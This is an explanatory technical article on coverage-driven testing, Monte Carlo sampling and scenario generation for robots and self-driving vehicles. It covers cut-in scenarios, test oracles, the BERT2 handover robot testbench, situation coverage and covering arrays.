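# Coverage-driven testing and Monte Carlo scenario generation for robots and autonomous vehicles

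## Why robots and autonomous vehicles need generated tests

Coverage-driven testing and Monte Carlo scenario generation are ways to test robots, self-driving vehicles and the software that controls them. Engineers generate many test situations by computer, run the machine or its software in each one, usually in simulation, and record the outcome. They use the records to work out how much of the range of possible situations they have tried, how often the machine failed, and which situations to try next.

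Older safety programmes for cars rely on a fixed list of tests. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, argue that such lists are not enough for a self-driving car. Its behaviour in traffic matters as well as its brakes and airbags, and software that has learned from data may respond differently when the same situation is repeated.

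### A car cuts in

A self-driving car is travelling at 60 km/h on a motorway when a car in the next lane, doing 40 km/h, moves into the space ahead of it. Traffic engineers call this a cut-in. Whether the cars collide depends first on the gap between them and the difference in their speeds. Dividing the gap by the speed difference gives the time to collision, which is the time left before impact if neither car changes speed. For a gap of 10 metres, it is 1.8 seconds.

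*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, contains a simple model of how a competent and careful human driver would react. The modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to about three quarters of the acceleration of gravity. At 60 km/h on a dry road, this driver needs a gap of roughly 10 metres to avoid hitting the slower car. Raising the speed to 70 km/h adds about 6.5 metres to that gap, and a wet road that halves the available braking adds about 2 metres at 60 km/h. The higher speed and the wet road together add about 11 metres, more than the sum of the two separate increases. An engineer who tested the two changes only separately would therefore underestimate the danger of combining them.

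So combinations matter, and there are many of them. The regulation lists twelve things that can vary in a cut-in: the speeds of both cars, the gaps ahead and to the side, the other car's sideways speed, the number and width of the lanes, the slope, the surface condition, the lane markings, the lighting and the weather. If each takes only five values, there are 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 244 million, combinations. At ten seconds a run, driving them all would take about 77 years nonstop. Five values is also coarse, since five speeds spread evenly between standstill and 130 km/h are more than 30 km/h apart. With ten values each, there are a trillion combinations.

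All this is for one manoeuvre, and *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) lists 21 kinds of driving behaviour and crosses each with six layers of operating conditions. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) found that the space of possible values stays vast even when scenarios start from real crashes, and that it grows exponentially once environment and behaviour are included.

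Engineers still use test tracks. Vass, Mattas and colleagues (2026) staged cut-ins on a track and used a mathematical safety model to grade the avoidable ones by difficulty. One challenge was representing varied traffic with a limited number of tests. Engineers do most testing in simulation, however, because testing exhaustively in the real world is what *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) calls "costly, impractical, and dangerous".

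### The basic terms

The *system under test* is the robot, vehicle or control software whose behaviour the engineers are examining. They often treat it as a black box, which means they give it situations and watch what it does without reasoning about its internals, because these are unknown or too complicated for such reasoning to help.

A *scenario* is a starting state plus the behaviour of people, vehicles and surroundings over time. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines it more loosely, as "a sequence or combination of situations used to assess the safety requirements" of an automated driving system. Scenarios can be described with varying precision. "A car cuts in" describes one in words. "A car cuts in at a gap of 5 to 40 metres" adds a range, but a person or program must still pick a specific gap before a simulator can run it. *RoadLogic*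 traces these levels of description to PEGASUS, a German research project, which distinguished four, from functional (words) to concrete (every value fixed). Generating tests mostly means turning less precise descriptions into concrete scenarios automatically.

The *operational design domain* is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the makers intend the system to work. Liu and colleagues tested a car for ordinary American city streets with a 30 mph limit, in daytime, in sunny or cloudy weather. Snow at midnight is outside that domain, so a tester can leave it out. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines the domain mathematically. Each factor, such as speed, road friction or lighting, has a set of possible values, and the domain is the product of these sets. A scenario is a single point in the domain, together with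 the details of how it starts. A narrower domain leaves fewer scenarios to test. In the cut-in example, restricting the car to daylight fixes the lighting at one value instead of five, which removes four fifths of the combinations.

A *simulator* is a program that calculates, step by step, how the vehicles and people move and what the system under test would sense. Replaying recorded traffic is not enough, because the system's own actions change what happens. *Toward a Full-Stack Co-Simulation Platform for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) gives an example with Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. When another car began to cut in, the gap was 7 metres in the recorded traffic but about 36 metres in the simulation, because Apollo had detected the car and slowed down. An engineer testing how Apollo handles a 7-metre cut-in would have run a much easier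 test without noticing, unless the simulator logged the actual gap. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving require evidence from simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and set credibility criteria for the virtual tools.

A *requirement* states what the system must do. For example, under the UN regulation a lane-keeping system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". A *test oracle* is the rule or person that decides whether the behaviour seen in a test was correct, and a requirement this general needs one. The regulation uses a model of a careful human driver. If that driver would have avoided a crash, the crash counts as preventable and the system must avoid it too. Liu and colleagues used a simpler rule. They ran each test case three times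 and counted a collision in any run as a failure. An oracle can also vary with conditions. In *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, the required time to collision increases when visibility is poor.

### Verification and validation

Verification means establishing that a system meets its specification, and validation means establishing that the specification is what people need. Usage varies. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) uses "validation" for the whole process of searching for failures in a simulated operating environment. The distinction is still useful because a system can pass one of these checks while the other remains in doubt.

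Liu and colleagues, for example, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, on cut-ins. They reduced the cut-in to two variables, relative speed and distance, because a tester who treats the car as a black box cannot set its speed. They used 11,701 recorded cut-ins to work out how these two vary in real traffic. They then sorted the possible cases into five risk levels by how hard the car would have to brake, and drew 36 test cases from the three middle levels, with more from the riskier end. Autoware.Universe had no collisions, but it over-reacted to the other car in 81% of cases, and most of these over-reactions fell in the most cautious category the researchers used.

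The software passed under the rule that a collision is a failure. But passengers and the driver behind might object to a car that over-reacts to most cut-ins. More simulator runs with the same oracle would not show whether the rule leaves out something people care about, so somebody has to examine the requirement itself.

### The 2017 proposal

Engineers can verify a system by testing it or by formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a model or program meets a precisely stated requirement in every case the model allows. The most popular form is model checking, in which a program automatically examines every reachable state of a model. Corso and colleagues note that formal methods often scale badly to large problems because they must account for every possible execution. Engineers could prove properties of small neural networks, they wrote, but networks with millions of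 parameters were generally too large.

Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) proposed a way round this in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*. The paper grew out of a week of discussion among philosophers and engineers at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. It is about machine ethics, and in particular how to make sure that an autonomous system does what a society has decided it ought to do. They thought that a fully formal proof was likely to be unrealistic for a complete, complex system, partly because of its complexity and partly because some components learn from data and contain no explicit rules to reason about. Engineers could still prove things about core parts. For the rest, they recommended coverage-driven analysis, with Monte Carlo techniques and "dynamic test refinement", as a "practical alternative to fully formal verification".

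According to the paper, testing "is not as exhaustive as formal proof, but can cover many more scenarios." This presumably means that a proof covers every case only within its model, while tests can run the whole machine, including its sensors and learned components, in situations that no tractable model contains.

The paper names the techniques in a single sentence but gives no algorithm or measure of coverage, and it leaves "dynamic test refinement" undefined. That is reasonable for a position paper on ethics, and some of the engineering already existed, including a coverage-driven testbench for a robot that hands objects to people. The paper also says that ethical questions might need "sophisticated extensions" of existing test methods, without specifying them.

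### What the techniques do

Coverage-driven analysis measures what engineers have already tested. They list a set of items and record which ones the tests have exercised. The items can be lines of code or requirements, but for a vehicle the most useful ones are often situations. Nobody can run the 244 million cut-ins above, so the engineers might settle for testing every pair of values, such as every speed with every road surface and every surface with every kind of lighting. Twelve factors with five values each give 1,650 such pairs. A single run contains 66 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen runs can include them all. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* adopts this kind of target, for pairs or triples. The resulting percentage counts only the listed items, so if nobody thought to list low sun, the tests can reach full coverage without including it.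 The percentage also gives a situation that arises every day the same weight as one that arises once in ten years.

Monte Carlo sampling is for finding out how often the system fails. A computer draws scenarios at random from a probability distribution, ideally one that matches real traffic, and the share of runs that end in failure is an estimate of the failure probability. Corso and colleagues write this probability as

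P<sub>fail</sub> = E[1{f(x) ∉ ψ}]

Here x is everything the surroundings do during a run, f(x) is the resulting sequence of events, and ψ is the set of sequences that satisfy the safety requirement. The bracket equals one when the run violates the requirement and zero otherwise, so its average, E, is the probability of failure.

Autoware.Universe passed all 36 cut-in cases, but in a separate part of their study, Liu and colleagues estimated that it would crash 3.01 times per thousand miles in simulated town traffic, about a thousand times the human rate. Hand-picked tests can't be used to estimate a crash rate either. The software collided in 79% of the cases in which a person crossed the road away from a crosswalk, but the researchers had deliberately favoured risky cases, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary traffic. Random sampling from realistic traffic avoids this distortion, but when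 crashes are rare, nearly all the runs are uneventful. Testers therefore use importance sampling, as Liu and colleagues did. They draw dangerous scenarios more often than they occur in traffic and weight the results to correct for it.

In dynamic test refinement, engineers or a program choose later tests based on the results and coverage of earlier ones. They may target a gap in coverage, such as the lack of any test combining rain with a narrow lane, or they may follow up on a near miss. For example, if a cut-in at 15 metres leaves the car 4 metres to spare and one at 12 metres leaves it only 1, a sensible next test is 11 metres, which a purely random generator would pick only by chance. Corso and colleagues describe the general method, in which each run is scored by how close it came to failure, such as the smallest distance between the two vehicles, and a search algorithm looks for scenarios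 with worse scores. The search may aim to find any failure or the most likely one, which is usually more urgent than a crash that requires several unlikely coincidences. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* applies this kind of search to scenarios from crash records, aiming to run fewer redundant cases than random generation does.

In practice, engineers combine the techniques. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes one procedure in which an algorithm first picks a small set of tests that covers the required combinations of value ranges. Monte Carlo sampling then draws specific numbers from those ranges, often according to how frequently they occur on real roads. Finally, a clustering algorithm groups similar hazardous cases, and the centre of each group becomes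 a test.

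## The parts of a coverage-driven test system

Coverage-driven verification began in microchip design. Mistakes are very expensive to correct once a chip has been made, so engineers first simulate the design to find them. *Review of Machine Learning for Micro-Electronic Design Verification* (Bennett and Eder, 2025) cites estimates that this work takes up to 70% of a project's development time.

The traditional approach is directed testing, in which an engineer writes a separate test for every item to check. In the lecture slides *Practical Techniques for Verification and Validation of Robots*, Eder lists its drawbacks: it takes a lot of manual work, the engineer has to redo the tests when the design changes, and the tests rarely exercise cases nobody thought of.

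Purely random inputs take less work to produce but tend to miss special values. Foretellix's *Verification, coverage and maximization* (2016), a blog post from a company that makes testing software, gives the example of an arithmetic unit that adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two 32-bit numbers. It has 2<sup>66</sup> possible inputs, far too many to try. In a million runs with numbers drawn uniformly at random, the chance that zero comes up even once is about 1 in 2,000, although zero is an obvious value to try when testing division.

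So the engineers sort the values into groups, called buckets or bins, such as zero, the largest possible number and small negative numbers. They then make the generator test every operation with every bucket, drawing a new number from the bucket each time. If they know that the unit multiplies numbers below 64 by looking up the answer in a table, they add buckets for 63, 64 and 65, where an off-by-one error would show. This is constrained-random generation, in which a program draws tests at random within rules that engineers have set. *NOVA* (2025) calls it the most widely used industrial workflow for checking what a chip does.

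In *Coverage-Driven Verification*, Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues (2015) applied the method to robots that work directly with people. They argued that a robot's software resembles a chip because both have many parts that run at the same time and exchange signals. Chip engineers could buy languages and tools made for this kind of testing, but the researchers found no practical equivalent for Python or C++. They therefore built their own *testbench*, the programs that feed situations to the system under test and record what it does.

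### One test, from the plan to the result

The robot in their study, BERT2, is a humanoid torso with two arms, and its task is to hand an object to a person. The person starts the handover with a voice command. The robot picks up the object, holds it out and signals that it is ready, and the person gives a second command to say the same. The robot then reads three sensors:

- gaze, which shows whether the person's head is turned towards the object
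- pressure, which shows whether the person is holding the object
- location, which shows whether the person's hand is close to it

Each of the three readings is either right or not, which gives 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 combinations. The robot should let go only when all three are right. It also stops waiting (times out) if a command or a reading takes too long.

Testing begins with a *verification plan*, which sets out what the engineers want to check and how they will measure coverage. The fuller version of the study, *Systematic and Realistic Testing in Simulation of Control Code for Robots* (Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues, 2015), lists eight requirements drawn from safety standards and earlier work on handovers. The researchers tested the 212 Python statements that control the robot's actions.

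The *test generator* works in two stages. It first produces an abstract test, which is a list of actions for the simulated person. In one such list, the person activates the robot, waits, listens for the robot's signal, says "ready", waits again and looks at the object. The generator then makes the list concrete by filling in numbers. "Activate the robot" becomes a voice signal lasting 5 seconds, and the first wait becomes 40 steps of 0.05 seconds. For "look at the object", the generator samples a head position from set ranges, including an angle between 15 and 40 degrees. The researchers split the work because choosing the actions and all the numbers together would be much harder. The split also allows any number of concrete tests to be generated from one abstract test. The sampling is pseudorandom, so the same seed, or starting number, always produces the same test, and an engineer can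 replay a failure.

The *driver* runs the concrete test in the simulator. It plays the voice commands and moves the simulated person, a floating head and hand. Simulated sensors respond to these movements, and the robot's code reads the sensors. Feeding readings straight into the code instead can easily create situations that would not occur in practice, as Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder (2016) warn in *Model-Based Testing, Using Belief-Desire-Intentions Agents, of Control Code for Robots*. The driver also has to react to the robot. In the example above, it waits up to 60 seconds for the robot's signal before it plays the second command.

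The *checker* is an automatic test oracle. It consists of small programs called assertion monitors, at least one for each requirement, which run alongside the robot's code. The monitor for requirement 1 starts when all three sensor readings are right, and it records a pass if the robot lets go within 3 seconds. The monitor for requirement 5 starts whenever the code closes the robot's hand. It looks up the position of the person's hand in the simulator and records a violation if the centres of the two hands are within 5 centimetres. If a monitor's starting condition never occurs, it records nothing, so a requirement may have no recorded violations because the tests never checked it.

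For this reason the *coverage collector* records which monitors each test triggered as well as which ones passed. This is requirements coverage. The collector also measures code coverage, here the share of the program's statements that the tests executed. Code coverage is easy to collect and shows which parts of the program no test has reached, but not what code is missing. Foretellix notes that tests can reach 100% even if someone forgot to implement half the functions. The third measure, cross-product coverage, counts combinations of events.

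The engineers then look at what the tests have missed and change the generator accordingly, which closes the loop.

### Three ways of generating the tests

The researchers compared three kinds of generator. The unconstrained one strings together random actions, so the simulated person may ignore the handover procedure altogether. The constrained one makes the person activate the robot properly at the start, then chooses the remaining actions at random.

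The model-based generator uses a model checker. The researchers drew up a model of the robot and the person by hand, as a set of states with timed transitions between them. They then gave a model checker called UPPAAL a property such as

E◇ (gaze right ∧ pressure right ∧ location right ∧ object released)

The symbol E◇ means that some path through the model eventually reaches a state where the condition in brackets is true. If such a path exists, UPPAAL prints it. The researchers removed the robot's steps from the path and kept the person's steps as an abstract test. They made four tests this way, targeting requirements 1 to 4.

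The table shows how many tests triggered each monitor and, in brackets, how many found a violation. The researchers wrote four versions of requirement 8, which is about the speed of the robot's hand.

| Requirement | Unconstrained (100 tests) | Constrained (100 tests) | Model-based (4 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Release the object if all three readings are right | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2. Do not release it if any reading is wrong | 30 | 94 | 2 |
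| 3. Decide within a time limit | 30 | 94 | 4 |
| 4. Always release, decide not to release, or time out | 100 | 100 | 4 |
| 5. Do not close the gripper when the person is too close | 46 (2) | 100 | 4 |
| 6. Start at restricted speed | 100 (100) | 100 (100) | 4 (4) |
| 7. Do not collide with itself at high speed | 14 | 22 | 2 |
| 8a. Hand always slower than 250 mm/s | 100 (100) | 100 (100) | 4 (4) |
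| 8b. The same, within 10 cm of the person | 98 (98) | 100 (100) | 4 (4) |
| 8c. The same, in any collision | 96 (91) | 99 (99) | 4 (4) |
| 8d. The same, in a collision with the person | 0 | 0 | 1 (1) |

The 100 unconstrained tests never triggered requirement 1, so they never checked whether the robot hands over the object when it should. Four model-based tests triggered every monitor. In one of them, the robot hit the person while its hand was moving faster than the limit.

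The constrained tests also missed requirement 1, even though 94 of them reached the robot's decision, because the constraint covered only the opening steps. The person still had to look at the object, hold it and keep a hand near it, and the generator left these actions to chance. A separate set of 100 unconstrained tests shows how unlikely they were to occur together. In 66 of them, the person never got through the two voice commands. In another 26, the robot read its sensors and none of the readings was right. In the other 8, exactly one was right. Constraining the opening steps avoids runs like those 66 but doesn't make the right readings more likely. The researchers could have added constraints on gaze, pressure and location too, but they note that writing effective constraints takes considerable skill and knowledge of the system.

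The model-based tests were by far the most efficient at triggering monitors, but there is less evidence that they are better at finding faults. All three methods detected the robot breaking the speed limit, which it did in every test. The collision with the person occurred in a single test, and the researchers had not aimed any of the four at collisions. Only the unconstrained tests revealed the robot closing its gripper when the person's hand was too close, which happened twice in 100 runs. In the first version of the study, 100 unconstrained tests triggered the same monitor 46 times without finding a violation, so this fault is easy to miss even with random tests. The model assumes that the robot and the person both follow the procedure, which probably explains why tests derived from it did not put the person's hand too close to the closing gripper.

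### The 33 pairs of events

Engineers measure cross-product coverage by combining values, as in the cut-in example, and excluding the combinations that should be impossible. Alexander, Hawkins and Rae independently proposed a similar measure for robots in 2015. Their measure, situation coverage, combines only external events.

For the handover, Araiza-Illan and colleagues paired each thing the person can do with each thing the robot can do. The person has 11 possibilities. They may fail to activate the robot, give the first command but not the second, produce any one of the eight combinations of readings, or disengage while the robot is reading its sensors. The robot can release the object, decide not to release it, or time out, which gives 11 × 3 = 33 pairs.

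If the code is correct, 13 of these should never occur. In ten, the robot releases the object although the person has not finished the commands, has disengaged, or at least one reading is wrong. In two, the robot has not yet received both commands and should still be waiting, but it decides not to release the object. In the last, it keeps hold of the object although all three readings are right. A test that reached any of the 13 would have revealed a fault or a mistake in the list, but no test did.

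The unconstrained tests reached 7 of the other 20 pairs. The researchers then wrote the missing pairs as properties like the one above and had UPPAAL look for a path to each. They turned each resulting abstract test into 20 concrete ones. These 160 tests reached 11 pairs, including the successful handover, which occurred 17 times.

In most of the pairs still missing, the robot times out, which was uncommon because it usually decided before its time was up. The person's actions in the abstract tests were already right for these pairs, so the researchers kept those tests and shortened the time limits when they filled in the numbers. The new set of 180 tests reached 18 pairs, all except the two in which the person does not complete the voice commands. The unconstrained tests had covered those two many times, so the 440 tests together reached all 20. Together they also executed the block of code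 that releases the object, which the unconstrained tests had never done.

### Coverage closure

Engineers call this stage *coverage closure*. Bennett and Eder define it as the point when the tests have covered every item in the coverage models and the system has behaved correctly each time. Others use the term for the work of reaching that point. In practice, according to *NOVA*, engineers treat coverage as closed when it stops growing or when they run out of time.

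Coverage usually stops growing because random tests fill the easy items quickly and then mostly repeat them. In *SIMT-Aware Lockstep Verification and Functional-Coverage Closure Methodology for an Open-Source RISC-V GPGPU* (2026), a study of an open-source graphics processor, 90 additional random programs filled no new items, while 57 programs from a generator aimed at particular gaps filled the ones they targeted. In one case, however, the researchers also had to correct the item's definition, because no test could have reached it as first written.

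To close a gap in coverage, Araiza-Illan and colleagues suggest running more random tests first, then adding constraints or using a model, and writing a test by hand only as a last resort. But more tests are not always the answer, because the gap may also come from a fault in the robot's code, a badly written requirement or a testbench that cannot produce the situation. In their first study, the monitor for requirement 4 gave no verdict in 2 of the 100 unconstrained tests, because the person had activated the robot so late that the simulation ended before the check finished. An engineer has to decide whether to lengthen the simulation, change the monitor or dismiss such cases as trivial.

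Automating this work has proved hard even for chips. Bennett and Eder found that after more than 20 years of research on applying machine learning to it, chip companies still relied heavily on random simulation directed by experts. *Spec2Cov* (2026) describes a newer system in which a language model reads the specification, writes tests, runs them in a simulator and uses the coverage report to write more. Across 26 chip designs, the system reached full coverage on the simpler ones but at most 49% on the more complex ones.

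### Where the loop breaks

Once built, the loop runs mostly by itself, but it depends on things people write by hand and cannot detect most mistakes in them.

The monitors are one example. Requirement 5 refers to a person who is "too close", which the researchers defined as 5 centimetres between the centres of the robot's hand and the person's hand. They ignored the person's head, so the monitor would record a pass even if the gripper closed next to the person's face.

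A mistake in a hand-built model may keep the generator from ever producing some tests, but it does not make a test result false, since the test still runs on the real code. The handover model leaves out the exact positions of bodies in space, so the researchers could not use it to target requirement 5 and could check that requirement only in the simulator.

The coverage plan can also omit something important. None of the 33 pairs includes the position of the person's hand when the gripper closes, so tests can cover all 20 possible pairs without producing the situation that caused the violation of requirement 5.

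The best figures on such omissions come from chip verification. In *Coverage-Oriented Verification of Banias*, Gluska (2003) classified the 360 design faults that Intel's engineers found in the last six months before sending a laptop processor for manufacture. The engineers had defined 1.3 million conditions to cover, and coverage work took about 12% of the verification staff effort. Yet 160 of the faults were in functions outside the coverage plan, many because the team had left those functions until late. Another 37 were in functions the plan included, but in specific cases it overlooked. The engineers found only 19 faults by analysing gaps in coverage, and 17 of these were in one unit.

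Still, Gluska judged that at least 10 of those 19 would probably have reached the finished chip otherwise. The productive unit was also the most complex one, and its engineers had been so short of time that they had to trim the coverage plan to the riskiest features. The plans for other units were often too detailed. One list had several million combinations, and its gaps showed no clear pattern, so the team replaced it with several smaller lists.

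### Agents in place of hand-written properties

In later work on robots, the Bristol researchers tried to reduce the manual effort in model-based generation by replacing the timed model with *belief-desire-intention agents*. These are programs that choose a plan based on their current beliefs and goals. One agent plays the person, others play the robot and its sensors, and a controlling agent assigns beliefs, such as "request two legs" or "you are bored". The plans the agents then carry out become an abstract test.

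The task was now to assemble a table, with BERT2 handing over four legs one at a time. The controlling agent had 38 beliefs to choose from, which makes 2<sup>38</sup>, or about 275 billion, possible sets. Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder (2016), in *Intelligent Agent-Based Stimulation for Testing Robotic Software in Human-Robot Interactions*, used a learning method called Q-learning to pick useful ones. The program keeps a score Q(p, b) for adding belief b after plan p, and updates it after each run:

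Q(p, b) ← (1 − α) Q(p, b) + α [r + γ max<sub>b′</sub> Q(p′, b′)]

Here r is the reward, p′ is the plan that follows, α sets how fast the scores change, and γ sets the weight given to later rewards. The reward was +100 when a run covered as many of the agents' plans as possible and −100 when it covered few. The scores settled after about 300 runs, or three hours.

The learned tests reached the highest code coverage of any method, without anyone choosing the beliefs by hand. The result was less clear for requirements. The requirement to release a leg when the person is ready came up in 24 of the 134 learned tests (18%) and 1 of the 100 random tests. It came up far more often in the tests built from hand-picked beliefs, in 91 of 138 (66%). The random tests found the most cases of the gripper closing too near the person's hand, 20 in 100 tests, compared with 11 in the 134 learned tests. The reward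 also depended on covering the agents' plans, which the researchers had written, so the learning program could not discover behaviour missing from their model.

*Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software* (Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder, 2016) compared agents directly with model checking. For the table task, the agents took about 6 hours to build and the timed model about 10.5. Model checking also needed 91 hand-written properties. The researchers ran 160 tests per method against six requirements. The agent-based tests found violations of four requirements, the model-checking tests of three and the random tests of two. Only 2 of the 160 agent-based tests violated the requirement that put the agents ahead, so their lead could be due to chance. Random tests again found most of the gripper violations, with 31 compared to 4 for the agents and 2 for model checking.

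In the same study, the three methods performed about equally well when testing a home-care robot that shared a flat with a small dog. When the robot collided with the dog, it fell over and could not get up. This ended its current job and prevented all later ones, so a better generator was of little use until someone fixed the problem.

Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2019), in *An Agency-Directed Approach to Test Generation for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, applied agents to road traffic. They wanted pedestrians to step in front of a car travelling at about 20 mph, close enough to require a reaction but far enough away for the car to avoid them. With three pedestrians moving at random, 42.7% of 1,000 tests produced this situation. The share rose to 56.0% when the pedestrians walked along the pavement and crossed at a random moment, and to 85.5% when they crossed as the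 car came within a set distance. The last rule took only four more lines of code than crossing at random, though the agents used about four times as much computing time. The car drove straight on at constant speed, so the experiment measured how often the tests set up the situation but did not examine how a real driving system would have handled it.

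## Defining a space of situations and measuring its coverage

Code coverage and requirements coverage measure tests against what people have already written, so they are little help in finding what people forgot. Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015), in *Situation coverage*, illustrate this with a courier robot on a fast city road. Cars pile up ahead, and the robot decides to leave the road and stop on the grass before it reaches a crowd of children. But snow covers the grass, the software has no plan for snow, and the robot keeps sliding towards the children.

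Suppose the software distinguishes dry, wet and icy weather. Tests in these three conditions can execute every line of code that deals with weather and still omit snow, because the code has no case for it. Tests based on the requirements will also omit snow if nobody wrote a requirement about it. This is a failure of validation, since the robot may still meet its specification.

The researchers propose instead to list the external situations the robot could meet, without consulting its code or detailed requirements, and to measure how many of them the tests have included. They call this *situation coverage*. It still depends on someone thinking of conditions such as snow, but they hope that a person listing types of ground and weather is more likely to do so than one working through a specification, and less likely to repeat the programmers' mistakes.

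Machine learning is another reason to measure coverage of situations. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that measures of code structure do not apply to many machine-learning components. For these components, measuring coverage of the inputs may be the only way to judge whether the tests are adequate.

### Fifteen junctions and four road users

Alexander and colleagues work through an example with a simulated self-driving car. Roads can meet at any angle and have any width, so the number of possible road maps is practically infinite. To simplify, they let roads leave a junction in only four compass directions. Each direction either has a road or does not, which gives 2<sup>4</sup> − 1 = 15 junction shapes, excluding the case with no roads. They then choose four kinds of road user: cars, bicycles, lorries and pedestrians.

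If the car only has to pass through each shape and meet each kind of road user at some point, there are 15 + 4 = 19 items to cover. If it has to meet each kind of road user at each shape, there are 15 × 4 = 60. Each of these 60 combinations is a *cell*, and the basic formula is

coverage = cells tried ÷ cells defined

Tests that include 45 of the 60 cells have 75% coverage. The researchers want a coverage measure that engineers can calculate and can realistically bring to 100%. Engineers can't realistically test every possible map, even if each map has only a few junctions.

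The engineers also have to decide when a cell counts as tried. They could tick "lorry at a T-junction" as soon as the map contains a lorry and a T-junction, which a program can check before the run, or they could wait until the car meets a lorry at a T-junction and has to react to it. Alexander and colleagues prefer the stricter rule, although they expect a program that detects such meetings to be hard to write. In the Apollo simulation, the car slowed down and the gap grew, so an engineer who counted planned gaps would have ticked the wrong cell.

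Other researchers use the same words differently. *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) defines a situation as the starting configuration, before anything has moved. Two published percentages for "situation coverage" may therefore measure different things. Tahir and Alexander (2020) point out in *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles* that people also use different terms for the same technique.

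Even under the strict rule, a cell can be ticked without the dangerous case being tested. Suppose the car's software ignores how long lorries are. The car may start to turn right while a lorry is turning left and the back of the lorry is still in the way. This happens only with certain directions, speeds and timing, none of which are part of the cell. The researchers write, "You could tick all sixty boxes without running suitable cases." They suggest trying each cell several times, perhaps ten, with the other details chosen at random.

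### Cutting speeds and distances into bins

Junction shapes can be listed, but speeds and distances are continuous, so engineers divide them into bins, such as gaps of 5 to 10 metres and 10 to 15 metres. They count a bin as covered when a test falls inside it. This assumes that all the situations in a bin cause the same behaviour, or at least that the system fails in all of them or in none. Alexander and colleagues call this assumption the *uniformity hypothesis*.

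The assumption that one test represents its whole bin fails easily. In the cut-in example, the careful driver in the UN regulation needs a gap of about 10 metres at 60 km/h on a dry road. If a bin runs from 8 to 16 metres, a test at 14 metres passes and covers the bin, but a cut-in at 9 metres ends in a collision.

Moving the edge of the bin to 10 metres helps only on a dry road at that speed, because the driver needs about 21 metres at 70 km/h on a wet road. A fixed edge cannot match a boundary that changes with the other factors. With a real system, engineers also do not know where the boundary is, and they test largely to find it.

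*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* requires at least one test at the lower and upper edge of every bin where possible, and at any point where safety is known to change abruptly. Tests at 8 and 16 metres would show that the bin above contains both collisions and safe passes, but would miss a fault that appears only in the middle.

*Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tu, Suo and colleagues, 2023) presents GUARD, a method that uses a Gaussian process instead of bins. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts results between the tested points and gives the uncertainty of each prediction. GUARD estimates the probability that the vehicle meets the safety requirements at each point in the space, and the researchers then divide the space into safe, unsafe and unknown regions. They found that GUARD did much better than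 existing approaches on simulated scenarios with many parameters. The method assumes, roughly, that nearby points give similar results. A system that changes its behaviour abruptly at some speed or distance could violate this assumption.

### Covering pairs and triples instead of everything

Narrower bins make the uniformity hypothesis more plausible but increase the number of cells. Ten factors with five values each give 5<sup>10</sup> = 9,765,625 combinations, and halving every bin raises that to ten billion.

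Engineers can remove impossible combinations of conditions. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) does this with rules about which conditions can occur together. Removing combinations raises the coverage percentage without any new tests, so a wrong rule can make the tests look better by deleting a situation that does occur.

Covering each factor separately takes the fewest runs but guarantees little coverage of their combinations. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) used five factors: the speed of the car, the speed of a pedestrian or cyclist, their angle of approach, the initial distance and the time at which they appear. It divided these into 7, 5, 8, 9 and 6 bins, respectively, and reached 100% coverage of each factor with more than 1,000 simulated runs. Nine well-chosen runs would have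 been enough, because no factor has more than nine bins. The bins form 15,120 combinations, and a thousand runs can reach at most 7% of them.

Covering every pair or triple of values is a compromise between these extremes. Engineers do this with a *covering array*, a set of tests in which every combination of values of any two factors (or any three, and so on) appears at least once. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example with two factors that have three values each and two that have two values each. There are 36 possible combinations, but nine tests cover every pair of values.

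With ten factors of five values each, any two factors have 25 combinations of values, so covering every pair takes at least 25 runs. Covering every triple takes at least 125 runs, because any three factors have 125 combinations. The ten factors form 120 groups of three, which gives 120 × 125 = 15,000 triples to cover.

These minimums may not be achievable, but a simple argument gives an upper limit on the number of runs needed. A random run contains any particular triple with probability 1/125, so on average it covers 1/125 of the triples still missing. At least one possible run must cover at least that many. If a program picks such a run every time, it covers all 15,000 triples in fewer than 1,200 runs. The same argument gives fewer than 175 runs for pairs.

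The saving comes at the cost of missing failures that need more factors than the array combines. In the cut-in example, take a gap of 18 metres. The careful driver avoids a collision at 70 km/h on a dry road, and also at 60 km/h on a wet one, but not at 70 km/h on a wet road. Three runs can cover all the relevant pairs without a crash:

- 70 km/h, wet road, 40-metre gap
- 70 km/h, dry road, 18-metre gap
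- 60 km/h, wet road, 18-metre gap

Only a test that combines all three dangerous values is sure to reveal the failure.

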